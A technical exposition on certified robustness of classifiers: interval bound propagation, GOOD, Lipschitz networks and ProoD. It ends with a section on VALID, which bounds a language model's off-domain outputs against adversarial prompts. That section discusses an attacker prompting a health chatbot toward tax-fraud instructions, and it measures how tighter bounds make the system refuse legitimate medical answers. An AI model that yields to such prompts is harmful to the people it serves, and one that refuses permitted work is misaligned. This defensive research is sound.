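There are two classes, and the logit of the first exceeds that of the second by $h_1 + h_2$. At the input (0.5, 0.5) both hidden units output 0, so the logits are equal and the confidence is at its minimum of 50%.

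Now let each input move by up to 0.1, so that both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at least −0.2, and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has the same limits. After the ReLU, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.2. IBP adds the two upper limits to get an upper bound of 0.4 on the logit difference. With two classes and a logit difference a, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, so the certified bound is 0.599.

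The true maximum is lower because $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both reach 0.2 at the same input. $h_1$ reaches it only at (0.6, 0.4), and $h_2$ only at (0.6, 0.6). When both units are on, their sum is $2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 0.2. When only one is on, the sum is also at most 0.2. The highest confidence in the ball is therefore 0.550.

Each limit on a single hidden unit was exact, and the error came from combining them. The pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that real inputs produce fill a triangle, on which the sum never exceeds 0.2. IBP replaces the triangle with the smallest box around it, a square with twice the area, and no input produces the far corner of that square. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a small network. One logit stays below another by at least 0.3 throughout the region, but IBP's upper limit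 on the first minus the second is +0.6, so IBP cannot certify the label even though it is stable.

### Why the slack grows with depth

Every layer starts from a box that already contains impossible combinations and puts a new box around the result, so the excess compounds. A chain of identical linear layers without ReLUs shows how quickly the excess can grow. Each layer computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ from its two inputs, which rotates the plane by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. The initial ranges have half-width 0.1.

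| Layers | True half-width of each output | Half-width from IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 25.6 |

After two layers the first output is $(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = -2x_2$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, but IBP keeps only a separate range for each intermediate value, so its bounds allow for both being extreme at once. Mao and colleagues describe this for linear networks in general. The true half-widths come from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel, whereas IBP takes the absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

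They also calculated the expected size of the effect in networks with random weights, as at the start of training. For two linear layers with 500 units between them, the IBP ranges are about 18 times too wide. This factor grows with the square root of the width but exponentially with depth. Their formula implies a factor of more than 5,600 for six such layers. IBP therefore usually certifies nothing on an ordinary deep network, because an upper limit of several thousand on a logit difference allows a confidence of 100%.

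IBP becomes useful when training penalises wide ranges. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, networks trained with IBP adapted until the bounds were nearly exact. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP left 8.21% of test images either misclassified or uncertified, and a far slower solver lowered this only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the difference was larger, with 55.9% for IBP and 50.0% for the solver.

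This adaptation restricts the network. In a network of two linear layers, IBP is exact only if, for each input and each output, the contributions through all the hidden units have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that this leaves few signs free, for example only 19 of the 100 in a 10 × 10 map from inputs to outputs. They also compared four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Training on attacked images gave 81.2% accuracy, but the true ranges were only 0.001 times as wide as the IBP ranges. IBP training raised that ratio to 0.80 and lowered accuracy to 63.0%.

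Tighter bounds have not displaced IBP in training. Mao and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute this to the harder optimisation problems that tighter bounds create. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best methods for certifying labels still rely on IBP. Several of the newer ones propagate only a small box around an attacked image, or mix the IBP loss with an ordinary attack loss, and leave the proof to a stronger verifier after training. Kaulen and colleagues retuned these methods on equal terms and found that recent progress was smaller than published comparisons suggest, especially at larger radii.

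### From logit differences to a bound on confidence

Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), by Bitterwolf and colleagues, uses IBP to bound confidence rather than to guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. It does this by computing an upper bound on how far each class's logit can exceed every other class's logit.

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_k(x)}$ writes each probability in terms of these leads:

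$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{-(f_k(x) - f_j(x))}}$$

Let $D_{kj}$ be an upper limit on $f_k - f_j$ over the ball. Replacing each difference by its limit can only make the sum smaller and the fraction larger, so

$$\max_{\text{ball}} \text{confidence} \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{-D_{kj}}}$$

There are K² such limits, or 100 for ten classes. Ten of them compare a class with itself and are zero. If the other 90 were all 0.97, the bound would be 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.97)), or about 22.7%.

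One could obtain $D_{kj}$ by subtracting the lower limit for logit j from the upper limit for logit k, but this wastes precision. If $f_1 = 3h$ and $f_2 = 2h$ for a hidden unit h between 0 and 1, the separate limits allow a difference of 3, although the true difference is h and never exceeds 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore stop IBP at the last hidden layer and treat the difference of two logits as a single linear function of it, a device that Gowal and colleagues had already used for labels. If $w_k$ holds the weights of logit k, $b_k$ is its constant, and l and u are the limits at the last hidden layer, then

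$$D_{kj} = (w_k - w_j)^+ \cdot u + (w_k - w_j)^- \cdot l + b_k - b_j$$

This last step still leaves some slack, because the sum for class k combines the worst case against every rival class, and these worst cases may occur at different points of the box. The bound is nevertheless valid, and computing it for a new image requires no optimisation or search.

### A loss that survives the start of training

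Minimising this bound directly fails at the start of training, when the limits $D_{kj}$ are very large. If they are all 200, the terms e^(−200) are too small for a 32-bit number and round to zero, so the computed bound is exactly 100%. Reducing the limits slightly leaves it at 100%, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot lower the bound.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train with a looser bound. They replace every term of the sum by the smallest one that occurs for any pair of classes, which gives

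$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{e^a}{K}, \qquad a = \max_{k,j} D_{kj}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is a − log K, so it falls by the same amount as a, however large a is. Both bounds reach their minimum of 1/K when all logits are equal throughout the ball. Algebraically, the two bounds agree when all the terms in the sum are about equal, although Bitterwolf and colleagues write that they are often close because one term dominates. With ten classes and every limit at 1, the tighter bound is 23.2% and the looser one 27.2%. With every limit at 3, the tighter bound is 69.1%, while the looser one exceeds 200% and so doesn't constrain the confidence. The looser bound's gradient still gives the optimiser a useful direction, and the certificates reported after training use the tighter formula.

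Using a itself as the loss creates another problem. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so the network would learn to shrink its ranges and little else. GOOD instead uses

$$L(x; r) = \log\left(\frac{a^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

where the radius r enters through a. The table shows its effect for ten classes when all the limits between different classes equal a.

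| Limit a | Certified confidence | Loss L | Slope of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 13.1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 69.1% | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The logarithm keeps a large bound, such as a = 1,000, from dominating the loss. The slope is steepest around a = 1.4, where reducing a noticeably improves the certificate. Close to zero, the loss behaves like a²/2, which allows fine adjustments during training.

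The full objective adds the average of L over the outliers, multiplied by a weight κ, to the usual classification loss on normal images. GOOD applies IBP only to outliers, so the network need not have stable outputs around normal images. This is the main difference from certified training for labels, and GOOD keeps nearly all of the accuracy of ordinary training. Each batch contains 128 normal images and 128 outliers. The outliers come from a set of 50 million Tiny Images, so each one is typically used only once.

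### Raising the radius slowly

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, even with the logarithm, turning on the full loss at once makes training fail on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The network collapses to uniform predictions for all inputs and never recovers. This is probably because a constant network has an outlier loss of 0, the best possible, and a classification loss of log 10, or about 2.3. If the outlier loss starts near 13, giving up on classification greatly reduces the total loss.

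Training avoids the collapse by starting from an easier problem. The CIFAR-10 network begins with weights from a model trained to have low confidence on the outliers themselves, without a ball around them. It then trains for 900 epochs (passes over the normal training images). The radius grows linearly until it reaches 0.01 at epoch 204, and the weight κ grows to 1 by epoch 298. The MNIST network does not need such a starting model. It trains only on digits for the first two epochs, then κ rises to 0.3 over the next hundred. The radius grows from epoch 10 until it reaches 0.3 at epoch 130. A larger κ made training unstable at that radius without improving the results.

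Gowal and colleagues had needed a similar schedule to certify labels. Kaulen and colleagues recount how later work shortened such schedules with special starting weights and an extra penalty on wide ranges. The 900 epochs therefore partly reflect the techniques available in 2020.

### Outliers that look like training images

The certified loss assumes that the outliers are out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images, but the remaining images include pictures of dogs, ships and other CIFAR-10 classes.

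Suppose one of these is a dog. A certificate of 23% around it means that no class has a probability above 23% at that picture. A dog from the normal training set with nearly the same features will have nearly the same logits, so its confidence must be low too. The classification loss favors higher confidence on the training dog, but the certified loss is hard to reduce without lowering that confidence, because it also depends on the worst case in the ball and on the slack of IBP. The model therefore becomes less confident on dogs in general, and on other classes for the same reason.

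Quantile training avoids part of this conflict. For each batch, the method computes L(x; r) for all outliers and sorts them by this loss. In GOOD-80, the 80% with the smallest values keep the certified loss. The other 20% get L(x; 0), where the ball has radius zero, so the loss penalizes high confidence only at the image itself. GOOD-100 applies the certified loss to every outlier, and GOOD-0 applies it to none, which makes GOOD-0 a variant of outlier exposure.

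The training procedure identifies difficult outliers from the current network's bounds, not from labels assigned in advance, so the selection changes during training. In sample batches from near the end of training, the exempt images for CIFAR-10 included some with objects from CIFAR-10 classes. The exempt images for MNIST tended to be darker, and those for SVHN tended to contain few objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report average confidences for CIFAR-10 that show the conflict. The outliers are CIFAR-100 images, and the certified bounds hold within a radius of 0.01.

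| Network | Confidence on CIFAR-10 test images | Confidence on outliers | Certified bound around outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-0 | 81.0% | 18.9% | 100.0% |
| GOOD-40 | 77.1% | 21.4% | 84.7% |
| GOOD-80 | 64.1% | 23.1% | 64.4% |
| GOOD-95 | 53.1% | 25.8% | 52.0% |

Applying the certified loss to more outliers improves the bounds but also lowers confidence on normal images, from 81.0% to 53.1%. For GOOD-80, the average bound around an outlier is still about as high as the average confidence on a normal image. The method does much better when outliers differ clearly from normal images. On SVHN, GOOD-100 has an average confidence of 91.5% on house numbers, and its certified bound around CIFAR-100 images averages 16.7% at radius 0.03.

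Low confidence at an outlier does not ensure a useful bound around it. The MNIST version of GOOD-100 has an average confidence of 27.1% on handwritten letters, but its certified bounds at radius 0.3 average 99.2%.

### The chimpanzee photograph

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 classifiers on one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee. An ordinary network classified it as a dog with 100% confidence. The network trained with outlier exposure had 15% confidence, CCU 18% and GOOD-80 12%, all close to the minimum of 10%.

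They then searched the ball of radius 0.01 for an image that maximised the outlier exposure network's confidence. The altered image looks the same to a person. The outlier exposure network now had 100% confidence that it was a dog, and CCU had 99%, although the search had not targeted CCU. GOOD-80 gave 15%, and ACET, which trains on attacked outliers but provides no certificate, gave 13%.

Only GOOD-80 has a proven bound here, which keeps its confidence below 22.7% for each of the ten classes at every point in the ball. One point in the ball has a confidence of 15%, so the true maximum lies between 15% and 22.7%. This photograph is a favourable case, since GOOD-80's average bound on CIFAR-100 images is 64.4%.

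### Scores that cannot change quickly

IBP computes new limits for each ball. Another approach restricts how fast the network's output can change anywhere, and then a certificate follows from the output at a single point. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. For a single score s with constant 1, and for the l2 norm,

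$$s(x) - r \;\le\; s(x') \;\le\; s(x) + r \qquad \text{whenever } \|x' - x\|_2 \le r$$

If an outlier's score is −3, no change of length 0.5 can raise it above −2.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Lipschitz Thinking* as the kind of certificate that needs the least computation, since it takes only one pass through the network.

The difficulty is finding L. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector, and the ReLU has constant 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid constant for the whole network. In the example with two hidden units, the first layer and the final sum each have constant √2, so L is at most 2. Over an l2 ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), the logit difference therefore cannot exceed 0.2, which is the true maximum. The l-infinity ball of the same radius fits into an l2 ball of radius 0.141,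 for which the bound is 0.283, still tighter than IBP's 0.4.

The Lipschitz bound does even better on the chain of rotating layers. After eight layers the product of the constants is 16, which is the true stretch, while the IBP ranges are 16 times too wide. Both methods multiply worst cases layer by layer, but a rotation preserves Euclidean length and does not preserve boxes aligned with the axes. In ordinary trained networks, the worst directions of successive layers do not line up, and Brau and colleagues note that the product is usually far too large. A large L makes the certified radius tiny, because the radius is inversely proportional to L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) states this relation for labels. Most researchers therefore constrain every layer to have constant 1 during training.

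A network with a known Lipschitz constant also gives confidence bounds. If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant 1 in the l2 norm, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 r within an l2 ball of radius r, so $D_{kj}$ is the difference at the outlier plus √2 r. For CIFAR-10, an l2 ball must have radius 0.554 to contain the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01. If all ten logits are equal at the outlier, the GOOD formula then gives a confidence bound of 19.6%, similar to the bound for the chimpanzee.

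But the constraint also applies to normal images. For such a network to have 99% confidence, the top logit must lead by about 6.8, which is possible only for images at least 6.4 away in Euclidean distance from every image with ten equal logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten would shorten this distance to 0.64, but it would also multiply L by ten, and the 19.6% bound would no longer hold. Low certified confidence around an outlier therefore rules out high confidence nearby, and with a global constant the excluded zone is the same size everywhere.

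### Learning the distance to the data

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello et al., 2023) applies the idea to detection without classes. The training data contain only normal inputs, and the network outputs a single score for how normal an input is. The ideal score is the signed distance function, which is the Euclidean distance to the edge of the region that normal inputs occupy, positive inside and negative outside. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it changes at the maximum rate this allows almost everywhere, so a certificate based on it gives the largest possible radius. For example, an input with an ideal score of −3 is exactly 3 from the edge.

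To learn this function, they train a network against artificial outliers. The layers are rotations or reflections, and the activation function sorts small groups of values instead of setting some to zero. With y = 1 for normal inputs and y = −1 for artificial outliers, the loss is

$$\lambda \max(0,\, m - y\,s(x)) - y\,s(x)$$

where m is a margin and λ a weight. The first term penalises inputs on the wrong side or too close to the edge. The second pushes normal scores up and outlier scores down without end, and only the Lipschitz constraint stops it. Béthune and colleagues prove that the minimiser approximates the signed distance, provided that the artificial outliers fill the space around the normal region up to a small gap. They generate them by starting from random noise and moving it towards the network's current boundary, then retraining and repeating. Unlike GOOD, the method needs no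 collection of outlier photographs.

The certificate directly gives a certified AUC. Béthune and colleagues let the attacker change both kinds of input, lowering normal scores by r and raising outlier scores by r, so the two move towards each other by 2r. Their printed formula shifts the normal scores by 2r in the wrong direction, which would make the AUC rise under attack, but their reported values correctly fall as the radius grows. GAUC lets the attacker change only the outliers, so for this score the certified AUC at radius r equals the GAUC at radius 2r.

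They trained one network for each class and used the other nine classes as outliers in the test.

| l2 radius of the certificate | MNIST, average AUC | CIFAR-10, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| 8/255 | 93.2% | 53.1% |
| 36/255 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

The MNIST guarantees cover only small changes. The largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius 72/255 has a radius of only 0.01, compared with the 0.3 that GOOD uses on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the score hardly separates the classes even without an attack. Training on cats and testing on dogs gave an AUC of barely 55%, where chance level is 50%. Béthune and colleagues point to the Euclidean distance between pixels, which reflects the content of photographs poorly. CCU has much the same weakness.

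CCU's mixing formula can use a normality score to bound a classifier's confidence, which the score does not do alone. If a logistic function turns the score into $p(\text{in}|x)$, a score of −3 and a radius of 0.5 give a probability of at most 7.6% throughout the ball. With ten classes, the mixed confidence is then at most 16.8%, whatever the classifier outputs.

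## A certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD applies interval bounds to the whole classifier, so one network must both classify images accurately and keep its intervals narrow. CCU's mixing formula makes it possible to separate these tasks, because its bound on confidence depends only on p(in|x), the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution. However, CCU estimates p(in|x) with Gaussian mixtures, which are too crude for outliers that resemble the training images. Meinke and colleagues replaced the mixtures with a discriminator, a small neural network trained with IBP, and left the classifier uncertified. They named the combination ProoD, for Provable out-of-Distribution detector.

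### One bound for all classes

The discriminator outputs a single logit g(x), which the logistic function turns into a probability:

$$p(\text{in}|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

Let $\bar g$ be the upper limit that IBP gives for g over a ball of radius r. The logistic function is increasing, so the mixing formula gives

$$\max_{\text{ball}} \text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac1K + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar g}}$$

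If $\bar g$ is −2, then p(in|x) is at most 0.119 throughout the ball. With ten classes, confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.119, or 0.207. This bound does not depend on the classifier, so it holds even if the classifier has a hundred layers or components for which interval bounds are too loose to be useful.

GOOD must limit how far each class's score can exceed every other class's, which takes 90 limits for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. ProoD needs one limit for any number of classes, because its bound already allows for a classifier that is 100% sure of some class somewhere in the ball. Its discriminator also still makes a two-way decision as classes are added. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with its CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

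### Two ways to keep confidence low

If c is the classifier's own confidence, the mixed confidence is

$$\frac1K + p(\text{in}|x)\left(c - \frac1K\right)$$

The excess over 1/K is the product of p(in|x) and c − 1/K, so it is small whenever either factor is small. Meinke and colleagues train the classifier with a form of outlier exposure, which makes c low on most unaltered outliers. Even if the discriminator is badly wrong about such an image, the mixed confidence stays close to 1/K. For example, with ten classes, c = 0.15 and p(in|x) = 0.9, it is 0.145.

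An attack can push the classifier's confidence c up to 1, because nothing constrains the classifier between its training points. Only the discriminator can then keep the mixed confidence low. The mixed confidence stays at or below 0.207 around an outlier with $\bar g = -2$, but it can reach 0.91 around one where p(in|x) reaches 0.9. The strength of a certificate therefore depends entirely on the discriminator. The discriminator alone is a weak detector, with an AUC of only 62.9% when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution and CIFAR-100 images are the outliers, so ordinary detection depends mostly on the classifier.

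### Training the discriminator

For n normal images $x_i$ and m training outliers $z_j$, the discriminator minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \log\bigl(1+e^{-g(x_i)}\bigr) + \frac1m\sum_j \log\bigl(1+e^{\bar g(z_j)}\bigr)$$

This is the usual two-class loss, except that the outlier term uses the IBP limit over the ball instead of the logit at the outlier itself. An outlier with a limit of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with a limit of 100 adds 100. The term for normal images uses only the logit at each image, with no ball around it.

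For large $\bar g$, the outlier term grows at a rate close to 1, so its gradient doesn't vanish at the start of training, unlike the gradient of GOOD's tighter bound. Meinke and colleagues still gradually raise the radius from 0 to 0.01 and the weight of the outlier term from 0 to 1 over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs. They report that this training is very stable, whereas GOOD's sometimes fails, and that 100 epochs would have been enough on CIFAR.

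The network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with pooling in between. Meinke and colleagues tested ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between the number of parameters and the guaranteed AUC. This may be partly because IBP's bounds get looser with depth.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists three limitations of ProoD: low certified accuracy, dependence on external outlier data, and the poor scaling of IBP to larger models. ProoD does depend on outlier data, as Meinke and colleagues acknowledge. Certified accuracy concerns whether labels are stable around normal images, which ProoD does not try to guarantee. The scaling problem affects the discriminator but does not limit the size of the classifier.

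### Fitting the classifier around a fixed discriminator

The second stage trains the classifier on the mixed probabilities p(y|x), while the discriminator's weights stay fixed:

$$-\frac1n\sum_i \log p(y_i|x_i) \;-\; \frac1m\sum_j \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k|z_j)$$

This is outlier exposure applied to the output of the whole system. Meinke and colleagues call it semi-joint training, because the classifier adapts to the discriminator but the discriminator does not adapt in return. (The pseudocode in their appendix leaves out the logarithms. As printed, its outlier term always equals 1/K and has no effect, and minimising its other term would lower the probability of the correct class.)

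The mixing changes which outliers matter most in training. Suppose the classifier gives an outlier 91% for one of ten classes and 1% for each of the others. In plain outlier exposure, the loss is 4.15, which is 1.85 above the minimum of log 10. If the discriminator gives the same outlier p(in|x) = 0.1, the mixed probabilities are 18.1% and 9.1%, and the loss is only 0.03 above the minimum. Training the classifier on outliers therefore reduces the loss mainly for those that the discriminator misses.

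Training both networks on this second loss would destroy the guarantee, because nothing in the loss would keep the discriminator's interval bounds low. Raising p(in|x) increases the likelihood of the correct label for any correctly classified photograph, and the outlier term is evaluated only at single points, where the classifier can keep confidence low without the discriminator.

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator independently of the classifier because they regard the schedules for certified and normal training as incompatible. The discriminator uses a long schedule with a growing radius, while the CIFAR classifier, a standard 18-layer residual network, trains normally for 100 epochs.

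### Adding the discriminator to a finished model

The two networks can also be trained separately. In this variant, ProoD-S, Meinke and colleagues take a classifier already trained with outlier exposure and insert its probabilities into the mixing formula. Mixing preserves the order of the classes, so every prediction stays the same.

Training the discriminator separately gives a weaker guarantee than semi-joint training. One test used Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals, with flower photographs as outliers. The guaranteed AUC was 50.1% with separate training and 57.5% with semi-joint training. The ordinary AUC was 96.9% for both, the same as for outlier exposure without a discriminator. So an operator who cannot retrain a deployed system could add some certified protection by training one small network.

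Meinke and colleagues also attached the discriminator to a CIFAR-10 classifier built to resist attacks on normal images. That classifier has 58.5% accuracy when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and the combined model has the same accuracy because it makes the same predictions. The discriminator improved outlier detection, with and without attacks, in every comparison but one, where the AUC fell by 0.1 points. It also gave the robust classifier its first certificates around outliers. A system can therefore use one network for stable labels on normal images and another for certified low confidence on outliers.

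### Shifting the bias

The discriminator's loss weights normal images and worst-case outliers equally, which amounts to assuming that outliers are as common as normal inputs. As a result, p(in|x) is low even for many normal photographs. This makes the guarantees strong, but the mixing formula also lowers confidence on normal images, which can harm ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant δ to the discriminator's logit after training the discriminator and before training the classifier.

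The constant has a probabilistic meaning. If the discriminator were perfect, Bayes' rule would give

$$e^{g(x)} = \frac{p(x|\text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x|\text{out})\,p(\text{out})}$$

Adding δ to g multiplies this ratio by $e^\delta$. Multiplying p(in)/p(out) by the same factor, without changing either density, has the same effect. If normal inputs and outliers are equally common at first, δ = 3 corresponds to a change to about 20 normal inputs for every outlier, which lowers CCU's prior ratio λ from 1 to 0.05.

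The shift moves the certified limit by exactly $\delta$, to $\bar g + \delta$. The table shows the effect with ten classes on an outlier whose original limit is −2 and on a normal image whose original logit is 2.

| Shift δ | Implied share of normal inputs | Certified bound around the outlier | Highest possible confidence on the normal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.207 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.342 | 0.957 |
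| 3 | 95.3% | 0.758 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.957 | 0.999 |

A shift of 3 raises the normal image's ceiling by a tenth and the outlier's certified bound from 0.207 to 0.758. To keep the bound at 0.207, the limit before the shift would have to be −5. Any normal image with confidence below 0.758 now ranks below the outlier's certified bound, which lowers the guaranteed AUC.

The shift can be interpreted only approximately as a prior when the discriminator is trained. The equation above describes an ideal estimate at each point, but the loss penalises the highest value in a whole ball, plus the slack in IBP's bound, which tends to push g below the true log ratio. Part of the shift may therefore compensate for this effect rather than reflect how often outliers occur.

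Meinke and colleagues choose δ by performance because they have no application that would supply a prior. They train a classifier for each integer value of δ from 0 to 6, always with the same discriminator, and test them on held-out images from the source of the training outliers. Among the models with a better ordinary AUC than outlier exposure, they choose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If no model beats outlier exposure, they choose the one with the best ordinary AUC. This gave δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. They do not learn δ during training because the classification loss would increase it until the discriminator had no effect and the model became an ordinary outlier exposure classifier.

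### Why confidence falls along a ray

The discriminator is itself a ReLU network, so without further measures its logit could grow along a ray away from the data, just as a classifier's logits do. ProoD prevents this with a constraint on the last layer. If h(x) is the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer, then

$$g(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b, \qquad w_j = -e^{v_j}$$

Training adjusts the numbers $v_j$, so every weight $w_j$ stays negative. The entries of h(x) come from ReLUs and are never negative, so activity in the last hidden layer can only lower the logit, and g(x) never exceeds b. If b were 0, the discriminator could not give any image more than a 50% probability of being in-distribution. Meinke and colleagues had trouble early in training when b started at 0, so they start it at 3.

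The theorem concerns a ray αx with growing α. Beyond some α the ray stays in a single region where the network is affine, for the same reason as in the original ray theorem. In that region

$$h(\alpha x) = \alpha\,Ux + d$$

for a fixed matrix U and vector d. Each entry of the left side is at least 0 for every larger α, so no entry of Ux can be negative, since it would eventually pull the sum below zero. Now suppose that Ux is not the zero vector. At least one of its entries is then positive, and because all the weights are negative, the product w · Ux is negative. The logit is

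$$g(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(w \cdot Ux) + w \cdot d + b$$

which falls to minus infinity as α grows. Hence p(in|αx) tends to 0, and the mixing bound forces the confidence towards 1/K.

Suppose the detector's last hidden layer has two units, which output 0.2α and 1 far along some ray, with weights −0.5 and −1 and bias b = 3. The detector's logit is then 2 − 0.1α. With ten classes, confidence is at most 0.758 at α = 10, 0.207 at α = 40 and 0.1003 at α = 100, even if the classifier is certain of one class. Increasing b by 3 would only raise the α at which each of these bounds is reached by 30.

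The proof requires the last activation to be an ordinary ReLU. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant, could output increasingly negative numbers, which the negative weights would turn into a rising logit. Earlier layers may use leaky ReLUs.

### When the last hidden layer stops growing

The condition that Ux is not zero requires at least one unit of the last hidden layer to keep growing along the ray. If none does, the logit settles at a constant and the theorem gives no guarantee. The worst case is a ray along which all these units eventually output zero. The logit then equals b, its highest possible value, so the discriminator would be most confident that an input is in-distribution even when the input is arbitrarily far from the data.

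Checking whether Ux is zero for one direction x takes a single pass through the network. ReLUs and pooling scale with their inputs, so Ux is the output of the last hidden layer at x when all the network's offsets are set to zero. Checking every direction is much harder, so Meinke and colleagues searched for a counterexample instead.

They started from a random point on a sphere of radius 100, far outside the valid images, and used gradient ascent to maximise g, returning the point to the sphere after each step. After 20,000 steps, they increased the radius to 1,000 and took 20,000 more. They repeated the search to find 100 directions and measured p(in|x) along each. Even the highest value among the 100 fell to 0 as the distance grew. Maximising g reduces the activity of the last hidden layer, so the search was directed towards violations of the condition. It could still miss a narrow cone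 of violating directions in 3,072 dimensions.

In a milder test on CIFAR-10 models, Meinke and colleagues started from CIFAR-100 images and moved away in random directions. The average confidence of most models rose to the maximum, including models that had low confidence on the original image. Only ProoD and GOOD approached uniform confidence. The units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off in all the distant regions they examined, which keeps its logits constant. However, no theorem rules out a direction in which GOOD becomes overconfident.

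CCU's distance theorem is stronger because its computable threshold applies in all directions at once. ProoD's theorem treats each ray separately and gives no distance. In the example above, a slope of −0.0001 instead of −0.1 would also satisfy the theorem's condition, but the bound would not reach 0.207 until α = 40,000. If the condition held in every direction, a common distance would exist, because the slope varies continuously with the direction and so could not come arbitrarily close to zero. Computing that distance would require finding the direction with the slowest fall, a hard optimisation problem that Meinke and colleagues do not solve.

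The missing distance matters little for images, because the range of valid pixel values ends long before such a limit takes effect, and ProoD's ball certificates apply directly to valid images. It matters more for inputs without natural bounds, such as the dates in the patient records that Hoffmann and Klein studied.

### Small models that bound language models

Work on language models has used a similar division of labour to limit outputs outside the intended domain. A health chatbot, for example, should not explain how to commit tax fraud, however cleverly a user words the request. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the behaviour of a large model with a much smaller guide model trained only on text from the domain. In the paper's medical experiment, the large model has 8 billion parameters and the guide has 184 million.

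Let P(y|x) be the probability that the large model answers prompt x with the response y, and Q(y) the probability that the guide gives to y. The guide never sees the prompt. The method, VALID, draws a response from the large model and counts its N tokens, the word pieces in which such models write. It returns the response if

$$\log_2 \frac{P(y|x)}{Q(y)} \;\le\; kN$$

where k is a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise it draws again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. If M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system returns y, then for every prompt x

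$$M(y|x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot Q(y)$$

The proof bounds the probability of returning y on each attempt. The system can return y only if the large model proposes it, which has probability P(y|x), and y passes the test, which requires P(y|x) to be at most $2^{kN} Q(y)$. There are at most T attempts, so the total probability of returning y is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} Q(y)$. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) inspired the rejection rule with a related method for limiting the influence of copyrighted training data.

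With k = 5 and T = 1, a 20-token medical answer to which the guide assigns an average probability of 1/4 per token has a bound of $2^{60}$, which restricts nothing. A recipe for tax fraud of the same length, at 1/256 per token, has a bound of $2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$. A prompt that orders the model to repeat the recipe word for word doesn't help the attacker, because it raises P(y|x) above the limit and the system then rejects the recipe every time.

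The theorem bounds the probability of one exact response. Changing a single word of a recipe makes a different response with its own bound, and any of an enormous number of variants might satisfy a user. For responses of a given length, the bounds add up to $T \cdot 2^{kN}$ times the guide's total probability of going off topic. With the numbers above, this sum is below 1 only if the guide goes off topic less than once in $10^{30}$ responses, which no test could confirm. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and instead use the largest single bound, which they estimate from a finite set of off-topic responses.

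They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one response a year from such a set should certify a bound of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests per second is about 315 million a year, so this bound is right for a single response, which it would allow about 0.3 times a year. If the set contains 1,000 responses, the same bound on each would allow up to 315 a year in total.

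Tighter bounds make the system refuse more medical answers. A bound of $10^{-5}$ on every response in the off-topic test set lowered the score on a medical question benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a bound of $10^{-10}$ lowered it to 47.7%. Because the guide does not use the prompt, it cannot detect when a harmless sentence is the wrong answer. For example, "Once a year" is a sensible reply to a question about tax returns, but the system might also accept it as advice on how often to shower.

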